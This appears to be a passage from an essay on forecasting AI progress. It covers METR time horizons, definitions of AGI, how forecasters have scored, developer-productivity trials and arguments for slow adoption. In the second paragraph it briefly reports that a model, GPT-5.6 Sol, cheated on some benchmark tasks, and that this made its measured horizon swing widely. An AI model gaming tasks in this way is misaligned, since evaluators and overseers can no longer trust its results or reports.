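People who follow these measurements closely were surprised too. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year and gave 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours. She also wondered whether a time horizon still makes sense at that length. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take months consist of smaller tasks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them might complete much longer projects by dividing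 the work. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from a sense of the whole project that they never write down.

METR's original tasks can't show whether her new guess is right. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the expanded set take people 16 hours or longer, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR (2026) didn't consider any of these figures robust.

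The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. If the horizon doubles every seven months, an error that large would shift a forecast date by about eight months.

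Equal steps on METR's scale aren't equally difficult, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the harder increase in 2025, when the horizon was also doubling faster than before.

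### Definitions and rules that leave minds out

A forecast of when AGI will arrive needs a testable definition of AGI. In the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed judging systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. Under their definition, AGI need not be conscious or understand things as people do. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rated breadth separately. Deep Blue was a Virtuoso at one narrow task, while the ChatGPT of 2023 covered a wide range of tasks but only at the lowest level, "Emerging".

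*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, measures AI against a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence and gives each 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5 scored 0% on storing new long-term memories. The separate scores are more useful for forecasting than the total, because a system that scored 90% overall could still lack one ability entirely and fail at every job that requires it.

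Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long given an even chance that "Minimal AGI" will arrive by 2028. He defines it as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, set a much higher bar. Its AGI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. Legg and the panel are partly predicting different things, so the two-decade gap between their dates doesn't measure how much they disagree.

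Developers also write safety rules in terms of ability. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches it when overall capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from automated research rather than growth in computing power. The company can apply this rule without deciding whether Claude understands the research.

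It can still be hard to apply. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but lacked decisive evidence. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How well forecasters have done

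Many of the older predictions about AI, such as those that Armstrong and his colleagues studied, came without probabilities and are hard to score. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that asked for probabilities. The table shows how likely the two groups thought the results that models went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9% | 21% |
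| Score on MMLU (undergraduate-level questions) | 7% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20% | 44% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further out. A common way to score a forecast is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored

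(1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95,

and the experts scored 0.84. Anyone who had tossed a coin and said 50% would have scored 0.25.

One surprise doesn't prove much, because an event with a probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 times. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of getting all four. But faster progress in AI would make all four more likely, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake about the pace of progress than four separate mistakes.

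Forecasters recruited by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 had made a similar mistake. They expected the best score on MATH in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%.

Other forecasters have expected too much progress. Greenblatt had found arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of just over two hours. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that nearly all the forecasters it follows kept their dates for AGI or moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

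The newer forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also look cautious. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

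The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027, or in early 2027 if we start from the Mythos result. Most of the experts evidently expected the trend to slow or gave it little weight.

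The Forecasting Research Institute gives separate figures for experts, superforecasters and the public, but doesn't divide respondents by their views on understanding. Its figures therefore don't show whether people who deny that models understand also forecast less progress. A survey could find out by asking the same people about both and scoring their forecasts later. The two opinions don't have to go together, since Floridi denies that digital systems know anything but still says that they outperform us in more and more tasks.

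### Good scores and slow developers

In 2025 METR published a trial that tested whether AI helped experienced programmers with their real work. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

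The AI tools of early 2025 did well on benchmarks, but their scores were a poor guide to how much the tools would help these developers. One reason is that a benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a program can check the result, while the developers' code had to meet standards that nobody had fully written down.

Time horizons also depend on which people are timed. METR bases its horizons on skilled contractors who were new to the code. On a small set of METR's own tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes.

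METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI.

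A later pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. That is a large gain between model generations, but it comes from a single task whose result is easy to measure.

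OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the October figures, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Two points can't determine a curve precisely, but these horizons are far shorter than the ones METR has measured. Success rates also vary widely around the average, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

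In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the 80% horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores is 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure for the same model, and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

He seems to be right about the present gap, but an 80% horizon is a strict measure for real work. If a quarter of the tasks people give an agent are impossible or badly explained, the agent can't reach 80% at any task length. In OpenAI's figures, success doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, so agents are improving quickly at messy work too, though from a much lower starting point.

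Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar gap when it tried six models on its own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### The case for slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. Hospitals also have good reason to be cautious about adopting AI. Outside researchers found that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction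 to infection, missed two-thirds of cases.

This argument doesn't depend on whether AI understands anything. Hospitals would still need trials and staff training even if the system understood medicine perfectly. The argument is a forecast of how soon people will change the way they work, so a benchmark result can't refute it, and we can't use it to predict which problems a model will fail to solve. It should apply least where one company both builds the system and decides how to use it, as in AI research.

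### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Knowing what drives a trend sometimes makes it possible to predict when the trend will change, which can't be done from the trend line alone. *METR time horizons*, an online post, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computation.

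If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of the computation used to train a model, a developer can use ten times as much of it and raise the total by only 9%. If it already accounts for half, using ten times as much would multiply the total by 5.5. Developers therefore can't keep making large increases in reinforcement learning that add so little to the total, whether or not the model understands anything.

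The forecast is hard to score because METR's original tasks can't measure much longer horizons. Progress showed little sign of slowing by autumn 2026, at least at Anthropic. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks whose results can be checked, though it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

Knowing how a model is trained also helps to predict which skills will improve fastest. Reinforcement learning favours answers that a program can check, so METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding was predictable. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

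But knowing that a limit exists may not be enough to tell where it is. There is a mathematical limit on what a transformer can work out before it writes anything, so some researchers measured time horizons for models that had to answer without written reasoning. From data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The mathematical limit still holds, but the researchers had not been able to tell from it how much a larger or better-trained model could do.
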